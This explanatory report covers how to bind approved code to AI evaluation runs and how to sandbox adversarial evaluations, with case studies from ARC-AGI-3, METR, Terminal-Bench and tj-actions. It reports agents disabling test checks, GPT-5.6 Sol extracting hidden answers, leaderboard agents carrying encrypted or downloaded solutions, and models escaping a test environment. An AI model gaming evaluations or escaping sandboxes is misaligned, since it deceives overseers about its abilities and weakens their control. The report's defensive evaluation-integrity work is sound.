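# Binding Approved Code to Evaluation Runs and Sandboxing Adversarial Evaluations

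## The parts of an evaluation run and the people behind them

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an AI evaluation as a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and applies a grading rule to its output. An evaluation run is one execution of a fixed set of tasks against one model, and it produces a score and a log. These scores influence which models companies release and which products their customers trust, and policymakers increasingly want independent tests before release.

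A score is evidence only about the code that produced it. An evaluation is a program, or usually several programs by different authors, and a change to any of them after a reviewer has approved the test can change the score. Binding approved code to a run means ensuring that the run uses the code the reviewer approved, and keeping proof that it did. Many evaluations also execute code that the operator, the party that runs the evaluation and controls the machines, does not fully trust. The operator therefore confines that code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes, devices and networks the code can reach.

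Suppose an outside red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, writes 500 tasks for a laboratory's new AI agent. Each task gives the agent an ordinary computer job, such as sorting a folder of invoices, while the red team's attack program tries to trick it into leaking a password or switching off a safeguard. The red team also supplies a scorer, the code that decides whether each attack worked. A reviewer who belongs to neither side reads and approves the package. The laboratory, which also built the model, runs the tasks on its own machines and publishes the result that the agent withstood 460 attacks, or 92%. This is an adversarial evaluation, a test in which code or an agent tries to defeat a safeguard, a target system or a boundary.

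### What a run consists of

The simplest evaluations need few parts. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for writing and running evaluations, an evaluation has a dataset of inputs with their expected answers, a solver that puts each input to the model, and a scorer that compares the reply with the expected answer. One sample dataset contains short stories in which one character moves a sweater while another is out of the room. The model has to say where the absent character will look for the sweater, and a second model grades the reply.

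An agent evaluation is more complicated because the model acts. The model only produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool, and other code has to carry out the request and return the result. That code is part of the scaffold, which *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes as the "prompts, tools, and control logic" around the model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses the formula Agent = H[M], where M is the model and H is the code around it. Changing either one changes the agent being tested.

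The harness is the program that loads the tasks, calls the model, passes on its tool calls and collects the results. The word comes from software testing, where a test harness connects code to an apparatus that runs and observes it (*What makes a harness a harness*, 2026), but its use varies. *When Agents Fail* and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) use "harness" for the scaffold, while Anthropic separates an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness (or scaffold)". The two programs often have different authors, and a report that mentions only "the harness" may leave readers unsure which one the word refers to.

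| Part | What it does | Who supplies it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text and requests for tools | Laboratory |
| Scaffold | Gives the model prompts, tools and memory | Laboratory |
| Harness | Loads tasks, calls the model, passes on tool calls, collects results | Laboratory, perhaps from an open-source framework |
| Tasks | Hold the instructions, files and attack programs | Red team |
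| Scorer | Turns an outcome into a score | Red team |
| Environment image | Supplies the frozen file system from which each sandbox starts | Red team, on top of a public image |
| Settings | Fix time and token limits, number of attempts, reasoning effort, sampling | Red team proposes, laboratory enters |
| Log | Holds what went in, what happened and how the scorer judged it | Harness writes it, laboratory stores it |

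These parts overlap more than the table shows. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks often include their own scaffolds and that some model providers build tool handling into their interfaces. The agent's input may therefore come from the task, the scaffold and the provider at once, and can be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

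### The order of events

The harness first reads the tasks and settings. For each task it starts a sandbox from the environment image, copies in the task's files and runs any setup script. According to *Sandboxing*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to sandboxes in Inspect, each task instance gets its own sandbox so that instances cannot interfere with each other.

Next the scaffold sends the model its instructions and a list of tools. The model answers with, say, a shell command. The command runs in the sandbox, and its output goes back to the model as the next input. This loop may repeat a few times or thousands of times, and it stops when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

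In most designs, the scorer acts only then. It may read the transcript, which is the record of everything the agent wrote and did, or the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent announces a successful booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the 500-task example, the transcript may show the agent saying it kept the password secret, while the outcome is whether the password left the machine.

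Two recent benchmarks show how designers fix this order. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of seven machine-learning research challenges for agents, the harness creates a fresh directory with locked copies of two scripts and starts the agent. It records the agent's output as it arrives, stops the agent after 40 to 120 minutes, depending on the task, and computes the official score after the agent has ended. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of 85 physical-engineering tasks, gives the agent six hours, during which its container can reach only a relay to the model. The agent sees the instruction and the environment but not the grading rubric, and it gets no feedback on its score. The designers also decided in advance that a run gets another try if it fails on the provider's side before the first call to the model, and that a run scores zero if it ends with nothing to grade. Without such rules, the operator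 decides after the fact which failures count.

An evaluation's settings are as much a part of the test as its tasks. Anthropic describes two ways to summarise an agent's repeated attempts: the chance that at least one succeeds and the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds three times in four, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance of three successes is 0.75³, or about 42%. One line in the scorer determines which figure is published. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends that evaluators keep full logs together with the model version, the provider, the identifier of the code version and all relevant settings. It also warns that replies vary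 between runs even when the operator sets sampling randomness to zero, so a repeat run with identical code may give a different score.

### Two sources of untrusted code

Test code is any code that an evaluation executes and that the operator does not fully trust. People supply some of it before the run, including the red team's attack programs, scorer and setup scripts. Attack programs are hostile by design because they must be capable of harm to be a useful test. The laboratory must either trust that each one attacks only its assigned target or read the code to check.

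The agent writes the rest during the run. NIST, the US standards agency, observes that the ability to execute code gives an agent many new ways to reach unintended solutions. An agent need not be malicious to do this. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found agents that passed software tests by disabling checks in the tests.

Submitted code and the agent's code call for different defences. A reviewer can read and approve submitted code, then later compare what ran with what was in the package. Nobody can approve the agent's code in advance because the agent writes it during the run, so the operator can only limit what it reaches and record what it does.

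The parts of an evaluation may also run in different places, even when the evaluation is sandboxed. In Inspect, tools, custom agents and scorers run inside the main evaluation process, and only the work they explicitly request through the sandbox interface runs in the container. A scorer from an outside team may therefore run in the same process that holds the laboratory's access key for the model, while the agent's shell commands run in the container. This makes it more important to review submitted code before the run.

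### Who could gain from a change

Five parties have a stake in a run: the test author, the reviewer, the operator, the model developer and the reader of the result. One organisation may hold several of these roles, as the laboratory does in the example.

The test author benefits from a striking result. A red team that breaks the agent in 200 tasks gets more attention than one that breaks it in 40, and a scorer that counts attacks as successful a little too readily could produce the difference. A dishonest author could also hide code in an attack program to copy the laboratory's files. But authors probably change tests after approval most often for an innocent reason, to fix mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks of a well-known customer-service benchmark, and an author who discovers such an error late will want to fix it at once. Projects that accept outside tests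 have become more cautious. *Inspect Evals*, a public library of evaluations for Inspect, now takes code only from contributors it has approved beforehand, though others may add a listing that points to their own implementation. Unless the listing identifies an exact version, the code it points to can still change.

A reviewer saves time by approving without reading closely, and may also have money at stake. Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators who fear legal risk may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. It would also rule out any payment that depends on the outcome. Both works are about auditors and evaluators in general,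 but a reviewer who can widen an approval after the fact faces the same pressures.

The operator can save money and trouble by changing the evaluation. It might cut the number of attempts, swap in an environment image that starts faster, or patch a task that crashes on its machines. It can also run the whole set several times and publish the best result. The International Network's document recommends small trial runs before the full one, which is sound engineering but also gives the operator many scores to choose from. To address this, the document recommends tagging every log to mark the run as debugging, development or final.

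The model developer wants a high score on a test of skill and a low one on a test of dangerous ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts two episodes. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Meta's entry on a public leaderboard was a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed substantially from the model it released. These cases show that the model and the access to the answers need the same scrutiny as the code, although neither shows that anybody altered approved test code. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that assesses models before release, tries to test a version as close as possible to the one the public will get,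 with the same tools and safeguards.

Developers also hold most of the power in the arrangement, because they decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with employee-like privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

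Readers include regulators, customers, journalists and rival companies. They cannot alter the run, but they can misstate its result by quoting 92% without the settings or by treating resistance to these 500 attacks as resistance to attacks in general.

The work can be divided in other ways. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has launched a programme to test models on data their developers have not seen. The launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on many models. The company would then be the test author and would have to trust someone else's machines.

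### Digests, signatures, containers and virtual machines

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing one character gives an entirely different one. A cryptographic hash function also makes it infeasible to find two different files with the same digest. Without this property, a dishonest red team could prepare a harmless program and a harmful one with the same digest, show the reviewer the first and ship the second.

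A list of digests is itself a file, so it has its own digest. The manifest for the 500 tasks is such a list. It names everything that can affect the score, each item by its digest or exact version, so the manifest's own 64-character digest identifies the whole package. This digest identifies only the package's bytes, so it can't be used to tell whether the scorer is flawed.

A digital signature ties a person or an organisation to particular bytes. The signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anybody may hold. Software combines the private key with the digest of a document to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. If somebody changes the document, the check fails. In the example, the reviewer signs an approval record, which states that the manifest with a given digest may run, for what purpose and until when.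 The signature shows that the holder of the reviewer's key approved that manifest. It does not show that the reviewer read the manifest carefully or that the laboratory then ran it.

A container is a group of processes to which the operating system gives a restricted view of the machine, with its own files and either its own network or none. It starts quickly, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let code escape to the host. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel on simulated hardware, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the host. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. A virtual machine uses more memory than a container and starts more slowly.

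People use "sandbox" for both containers and virtual machines. Inspect supports both, but it also has a "local" setting that runs commands on the operator's own file system with no isolation. The label of a public container image can also mislead, because it may point to a different image after the publisher issues an update. Only a digest identifies a specific image.

### Three questions about a score

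A reader who sees the figure of 92% should be able to find out which code ran, and a description is not enough for this. OpenAI recommends that reports state the claim under test, the tasks, the model and its harness, the budget and the checks for cheating. Such a report would describe the run in detail but would not identify any exact file. The code identifier that the International Network wants in the log is more precise, but it normally covers only the source code, so the environment image and the model can change while the identifier stays the same.

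The reader should also be able to find out what the code could access. If an attack program could access the scorer's files, or the agent could access the internet, some of the 460 successes and 40 failures may have causes other than how robust the agent is.

The reader also needs to know which record shows all this. In the example, the laboratory built the model, ran the test, wrote the log and decides who may read it. The red team can compare the published manifest with its own copy, but this proves only what the laboratory was supposed to run.

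## Why a result holds only for the code that produced it

A small change to an evaluation's code can move a model's score by more than the gap between competing models, even when the model does the same work. The clearest example is how a scorer treats tasks the agent did not finish.

### Counting time-outs

Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks. It passes 300, fails 150 and runs out of time on the other 50. If the scorer counts a time-out as a failure, the score is 300/500, or 60.0%. If somebody edits one line so that the scorer ignores time-outs, the score rises to 300/450, or 66.7%.

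Dropping time-outs multiplies any score by N/(N − T), where N is the number of tasks and T the number of time-outs. Here that factor is 500/450, or about 1.11, which raises a 60% score by about 6.7 points. That is more than the statistical margin of error, which is about 4 points either way for a 60% score over 500 tasks. More tasks would shrink the margin but not the effect of the edit. The edit can also reverse a ranking. A rival that passes 320 tasks and never times out scores 64.0% under both rules, so it beats the first agent when time-outs count as failures and loses to it when they are dropped.

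In an adversarial evaluation, the laboratory may prefer to count time-outs as attacks that its agent withstood. If 50 of the 460 attacks counted this way had run out of time, counting those 50 as successful instead would cut the published share of attacks withstood from 92% to 82%.

Either rule can be reasonable, because a time-out may mean that the agent was stuck or that the operator's machine was slow. Inspect allows both. According to the UK AI Security Institute's guide to limits, Inspect still scores a task that reaches a limit, nearly always as incorrect, which gives 60.0%. But the institute's *Scoring Policy* describes a value that a scorer can return when it cannot reach a verdict, and Inspect leaves those tasks out of the metrics. Returning this value for time-outs would give 66.7%. Crashes involve a similar choice, since the institute's *Handling Errors* describes an option to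 score a crashed task from whatever state it had reached.

AI companies have calculated their scores on the same benchmark from different numbers of tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks, some of which do not run reliably on every operator's machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI uses 484. A model that solved 360 tasks would score 75.5% out of 477 but 72.0% out of 500.

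### What the harness lets the model remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that an agent has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for one model on the same set of games.

The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model carries forward only the notes it selects. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Both harnesses control the model's memory, which is part of a scaffold's job.

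The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% came at "max" and the 99.9% at "high". ARC Prize published the full set of results, which allows a comparison at equal effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
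| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly matters. With the Standard harness, it changes the score by up to 45 points.

OpenAI had already criticised the official harness in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% with that harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history. OpenAI argues that its settings are better because customers use the model with them. ARC Prize says the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and believes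 that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The two scores measure different things, and ARC Prize now publishes both with labels.

OpenAI's runs also differed in more than the "two settings". OpenAI set its history limit at 175,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes, while the official limit was in characters. It disclosed this in a note and said the two limits are nearly equivalent, because most of the text is game grids in which one character is about one token. That is plausible, but a reader who knew only about the two settings could not reproduce the run.

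People soon began comparing scores without saying which harness produced each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

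### What counts as a success

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task of length t is

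p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its usual scaffold. By cheating, METR means that the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

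| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Treating time-outs differently changed a score by a ninth, but here the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. One reason is that a strong model's time horizon depends on a few long tasks, and METR had no data on several of them after it discarded the cheating attempts. The suite also had no task longer than 30 hours when METR reviewed its method in March, so an estimate of 71 or 270 hours extrapolates far beyond the data.

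METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The standard rule is the easiest to defend, because a model that has read the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how well METR detects cheating, because the scorer counts an undetected cheat as a success.

The code that analyses the scores after the agent has finished also affects the result. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting program, which had included a term that penalised steep curves. The correction cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although what the models had done was unchanged. In a separate test, METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the added successes made the fitted curve steeper. A reviewer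 who approved the tasks and the scorer but not this program would have left a large part of the result open to change.

### Scaffolds that brought the answers with them

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks that agents carry out in containers. Developers run their own agents on it and submit the results to a public leaderboard, so each developer controls the scaffold.

QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's folder of tests, which decide whether an agent has passed, during its setup on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The upload does not prove that Pilot used the tests, but it makes the score unreliable as a measure of skill. According to Terminal-Bench, QuantFlow said it had uploaded the folders by accident when it adapted its own automated testing code for the submission. The maintainers removed Pilot and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

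The maintainers also removed OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock Labs, because its program file contained encrypted solutions. OpenBlock later apologised publicly. A third agent, ForgeCode, begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several trials it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file, so the maintainers set those scores to zero.

In all three cases, the extra material came in through the scaffold or from the internet, so the benchmark's original tasks and tests could have been intact. A check of only the benchmark's files would then have found nothing wrong.

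### Drift, undeclared choices and deliberate substitution

The code that ran can differ from the approved code for three main reasons. Honest drift happens when the code or its environment changes without anyone intending to alter the score. An undeclared choice is a decision that may be reasonable but that the operator does not report. Deliberate substitution is running different code to get a different result.

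A benchmark can drift even if nobody edits it, because benchmarks download other people's software, which changes over time. Buchanan, Linderman and Re describe this drift in *Benchmarks as Software*. They found defects of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released corrected versions. The corrections raised the scores of the 19 agents they compared by up to 12 points, but the ranking stayed almost the same. A comparison between agents may still hold after a change that makes the individual scores obsolete, provided every agent runs on the same version.

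A planned move to new software can have a similar effect. In January 2026, METR published a comparison of its old evaluation platform, Vivaria, with Inspect, using the same tasks and five models. The estimated horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. The confidence intervals were much wider than these shifts, so much of the movement may be noise. But a more sensitive task-by-task comparison showed that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old platform. METR suspects the two models were sensitive to differences in the scaffold, including its prompts.

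Undeclared choices often concern resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Both operators used the benchmark's recommended memory and processor allowances, but Anthropic's system stopped a container the moment it exceeded them, while the leaderboard's tolerated short excesses. Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 points higher with no cap than with the strictest one.

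Raising resources to as much as about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes and did not significantly change the success rate. Above that level, agents began to solve tasks they had previously failed, for instance by installing large software packages. A generous setting therefore tests a somewhat different skill from a strict one. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the operators have documented and matched their settings. This threshold is a rough guide, because Anthropic tested other companies' models less rigorously and the effect on SWE-bench was only 1.54 points.

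An earlier dispute with Terminal-Bench over OB-1 seems to have come from an honest mistake. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OpenBlock ran OB-1 with a 30-minute limit on every task, although most had a limit of five. This raised the limit on 75 tasks, lowered it on three and left two unchanged. The maintainers believed OpenBlock had acted in good faith, but they removed the score. OpenBlock reran the agent with the correct limits, and it returned to first place.

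The encrypted solutions in OB-1 are the clearest example of deliberate substitution, since it is hard to see how a developer would encrypt answers and include them by accident. Pilot's case is less clear because QuantFlow's explanation is possible. None of these cases shows an operator replacing code that a reviewer had formally approved, because a leaderboard entry does not involve that approval. They show that the same kind of score can result from an accident or from cheating, and it is equally unreliable either way, although motive matters when maintainers decide on a penalty.

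Version numbers help with drift if maintainers assign them carefully. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used a three-part number. A change in the first part means that operators must run the agents again, a change in the second that they need only regrade the old runs, and a change in the third that the old scores still hold. Version 4.0 itself required new runs because it removed eight tasks and gave every task a time limit of eight hours. But a person chooses the version number, so an operator can edit a file without changing the number. The number can also change without any relevant change to the code, as SWE-bench warns about the scaffold on its leaderboard.

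### Why publishing the code is not enough

Publishing evaluation code helps a great deal because it lets others read the scoring rule, run the evaluation again and look for false results. Terminal-Bench credits its community with finding the cheating on its leaderboard, and OpenAI could diagnose the ARC-AGI-3 harness because it knew how the harness worked. One might object that open code therefore makes special machinery unnecessary.

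But publishing code in a public repository does not show that the operator ran it. In the example with 50 time-outs, the operator could edit the scorer on its own machine, obtain 66.7% and publish the original scorer. A reader who inspected the repository would find a sensible rule that counts time-outs as failures. This could also happen by accident, if an engineer made the edit while debugging and forgot to undo it.

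Rerunning an evaluation does not show which code produced the published score. A reader who gets a different score can't tell whether the operator changed the scorer, used larger machines or had a lucky run. A rerun that matches shows only that the published code can produce that score. Many readers could not rerun the evaluation anyway. Each of ARC Prize's Standard runs of Astra cost between about $26,000 and $50,000, and about 85% of METR's tasks are private. When METR updated its suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available.

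The published code may also be incomplete. Terminal-Bench's tasks were public, but they did not show what OpenBlock had put in its agent's program file.

Terminal-Bench responded to the cheating by requiring a record of the agent's actions for every passing trial and having a model check these records for signs that the agent exploited a loophole. The records are better evidence than published source code because they describe the run itself. But the submitter still produces them, and a list of actions does not identify the exact scaffold or scorer used. Identifying those requires a manifest fixed before the run and a launcher that starts only the code listed in it.

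## Identifying the approved code and running nothing else

The manifest is a list of everything that can affect the score. A reviewer signs an approval record for that manifest. The launcher, a small program on the operator's machines, then starts only the listed code.

### Writing the manifest

The table below shows a possible manifest for the 500-task evaluation, with invented digests cut to their first few characters. In this version, the scorer uses a second AI model, the judge model, to grade some of the transcripts.

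| Item | Entry in the manifest |
|---|---|
| Harness and scaffold | Source commit 4be19c… |
| Software packages | Digest of the lock file, a07d52… |
| Environment image | Image digest 51fe08… |
| 500 tasks with their attack programs | Digest of the file list, c3b86e… |
| Scorer and analysis program | Digest e92417… |
| Tested model | Digest of the model's weights, 08aac1… |
| Judge model | Provider's dated version name, and digest of the prompt, 77d1f3… |
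| Settings | One attempt per task, 30-minute limit, sampling temperature 0.7, time-outs reported separately |
| Sandbox policy | New virtual machine for each task, 4 processors, 8 GB of memory |
| Network policy | No access except to the relay that carries requests to the model |

A commit is a saved snapshot of a project in Git, a version-control system. Its identifier is a digest of the files and their history, so it identifies exact source code. Git has traditionally computed this digest with the hash function SHA-1, but researchers have made two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. As a precaution, the manifest can also include a SHA-256 digest of the files.

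A lock file lists the exact version and digest of every software package the evaluation installs, including dependencies, which often outnumber the packages the author chose. The manifest lists memory and processor limits because they can change a score by several points, as Anthropic found on Terminal-Bench. It also lists the analysis program because a mistake in METR's curve-fitting code, which runs after the agents finish, changed published results.

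Digests also let an operator identify tasks without publishing them. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) measured the overhead of making coding agents write a specification and check their code against it. For an early stage, Hickey drew 30 problems from SWE-bench Verified and ran the first 15. The dataset's page gives no licence, so he did not republish the problem text. He published the 30 identifiers, the exact revision of the dataset, a digest of all 500 rows in a standard form and a digest of the 30-row extract that the agents read. A script rebuilds the extract from the original dataset and checks it against both digests.

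The digests in a manifest combine in layers. For the tasks, a program writes one line per file with its path and digest, sorts the lines and hashes the resulting list to get c3b86e…. Hashing the manifest in turn gives one digest for the whole evaluation:

D = H(n₁ ‖ d₁ ‖ n₂ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ n₁₀ ‖ d₁₀)

Here H is the hash function, nᵢ is the name of an item, dᵢ is its digest or written value, and ‖ joins pieces of text with a separator between them. If someone changes one character in the attack program for task 217, that file's digest changes. This changes a line in the task list, which changes the list's digest and therefore D. Comparing the old and new lists line by line identifies the altered file.

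The paths have to be in the list. If it held only sorted digests, someone could swap the expected results of two tasks without changing the list. The program sorts the lines because two machines may list the same folder in different orders.

### The approval record

The approval record contains D and the limits of the approval. In the example, it might permit three trial runs and one final run, on the laboratory's isolated test machines, until 30 November 2026. The reviewer signs the whole record, so nobody can change the date or the number of runs without invalidating the signature.

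The purpose matters most for hostile code. An attack program that is acceptable on a test machine with an invented password may be unacceptable on a machine with customer data, even though the code is identical. The number of runs limits how many scores the laboratory can choose from.

The record needs an expiry date because a signature remains mathematically valid indefinitely. Suppose the red team finds a mistake in its scorer and the reviewer approves a corrected manifest. Without an expiry date, the laboratory could still run the old manifest with the old approval, and every check would pass. Someone may also discover new flaws in the listed packages. But a reviewer who must sign again every few days will probably read less each time, so very short approval periods are also risky.

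The launcher also needs a list of reviewers' public keys to determine which signatures to accept, and anyone who can edit that list can approve any code. Requiring two signatures makes sense for hostile code, because an outside reviewer can judge whether the scorer is fair and the laboratory's security staff can judge whether the attack programs are safe to run on its machines.

### What the launcher does

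With the manifest and approval record in place, the launcher works through these steps:

1. It checks the signature, the expiry date, the permitted purpose and the number of runs left.
2. It downloads the manifest, computes its digest and compares the result with D in the approval record.
3. It requests each item by digest, saves it in a directory that no other program can write to, and computes the digest of the bytes that arrived.
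4. It mounts these copies read-only, so that programs in the run can read them but not change them.
5. It starts the harness from the same copies, with the settings in the manifest, and ignores settings from anywhere else, such as options that an engineer types on the command line.
6. If any check fails, it stops before the model receives a task.

The launcher recomputes each digest because a faulty or malicious server can return a file that doesn't match the requested digest. It can check only the name of the hosted judge model because it never receives the model's files. It writes the results of its checks to the log.

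A launcher must refuse to run the code when a check fails. If it only prints a warning and uses whatever copy is on the disk, as many programs do, an altered file will run anyway. SaltBench's script refuses to run a stage if the task file or the checker has the wrong digest.

A check may also be broken from the start. Hickey found one in SaltBench that compared a program's digest with the digest of a second program wrapped around it. The two could never match, so the code had used its fallback in all 78 cases. The fallback happened to read the same bytes, so no result changed, but he notes that such a check looks sound in every review. An operator can find such faults by changing one byte of an item and checking whether the launcher refuses to start.

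A launcher protects against mistakes and against outsiders who tamper with files, but not against a dishonest operator, who controls the machines and can replace or bypass it. An outside reviewer would need other evidence that the launcher ran correctly, such as a statement signed by the machine's hardware.

### The gap between checking and running

Suppose the manifest named the environment image by a tag, v3, instead of a digest. A tag is a label that its owner can move from one version to another. At 10:00 the launcher looks up v3 and finds that it points to the approved image. At 10:01 someone moves the tag. At 10:02 the launcher starts v3 through the container software, which downloads a different image. The check was out of date by then, a problem security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

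To close the gap, the launcher must use the digest for both the check and the download. The same problem can occur on the operator's own disk. If the launcher hashes a file in a shared directory and runs it a second later, another program may have replaced the file in between. The launcher therefore makes a private copy first, then hashes and runs that copy.

Hickey avoided a similar problem with the client, the program that runs the coding agent. The usual command starts it through a symbolic link, a file that only points to another file, and each update points the link to the newest version. He specified the exact path of one version instead, so his main experiment used a client two releases behind the current one.

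Coding agents have had gaps of this kind. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes two in Anthropic's Claude Code, which asks users whether they trust a project before running its code. Versions before 1.0.111 could run some of that code before the user answered. A later flaw let a malicious project send out data, including access keys, before the user answered. Anthropic has fixed both. Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey, only two deal mainly with time-of-check to time-of-use gaps.

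### The tj-actions compromise

In March 2025, an attacker used movable version tags to make other people's projects run malicious code. The projects used GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, such as tests, when someone changes a software project. These jobs can use components by other authors, called actions. Many projects used the action tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files that a change affects, and referred to it by a version tag such as v35.

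According to NIST's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, the attacker moved tags v1 through v45.0.7 to a single malicious commit on 14 and 15 March. Projects that used these tags then ran the attacker's code, even though their own files had not changed. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists access keys and private encryption keys among the secrets the code could expose.

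TAG Security's *tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromise* reports that over 20,000 projects used the action, while ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, gives over 23,000. Probably far fewer projects lost secrets.

Reports also disagree about where the secrets went. TAG Security says the malicious code sent them to an external server. SecurityWeek says they appeared in public job logs and that there was no evidence that anyone sent them elsewhere. NIST and ADGM also describe secrets in logs, so SecurityWeek's account seems more likely.

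A project that had identified the action by an earlier commit would have kept running the old code. Identifying it by commit would not have protected a project that switched to the malicious commit during those two days, because a digest fixes a version but doesn't show that it is safe. CISA adds that the attacker may have got in through another compromised action, reviewdog/action-setup. It tells organisations to check whether they used that action during a period of less than two hours on 11 March.

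None of this involved an AI evaluation, but a launcher that fetched its scorer by tag would have the same weakness. An attacker who moved the tag could change the scorer in every later run without changing the approved manifest.

Attackers used the method again a year later. The vulnerability database GCVE records that on 19 March 2026 someone with stolen credentials moved 76 of 77 version tags for Trivy, a security scanner. Hartman (2026) reported in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that the same campaign had compromised all 91 tags of an action from the security company Checkmarx. Earlier reports had mentioned only one.

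GitHub has begun to make digests easier to enforce. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced a policy that makes a job fail if it uses an action without giving the full commit identifier. But an action can bring in other actions, which may be hard to see. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a plan to list the commit of every action in the job's own file, including these indirect ones. A mismatch would stop the job before it started, and every update would appear as a change for someone to review. This is close to what an evaluation launcher needs, but the plan covers only actions, not datasets or models.

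### What escapes a manifest

A setup script that installs the newest version of a package can install different code each time it runs. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* reports that on 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The versions stole credentials and were active between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. A harness that fetched the newest version during those hours could have run the malicious code even though its manifest had not changed, possibly exposing the laboratory's access keys.

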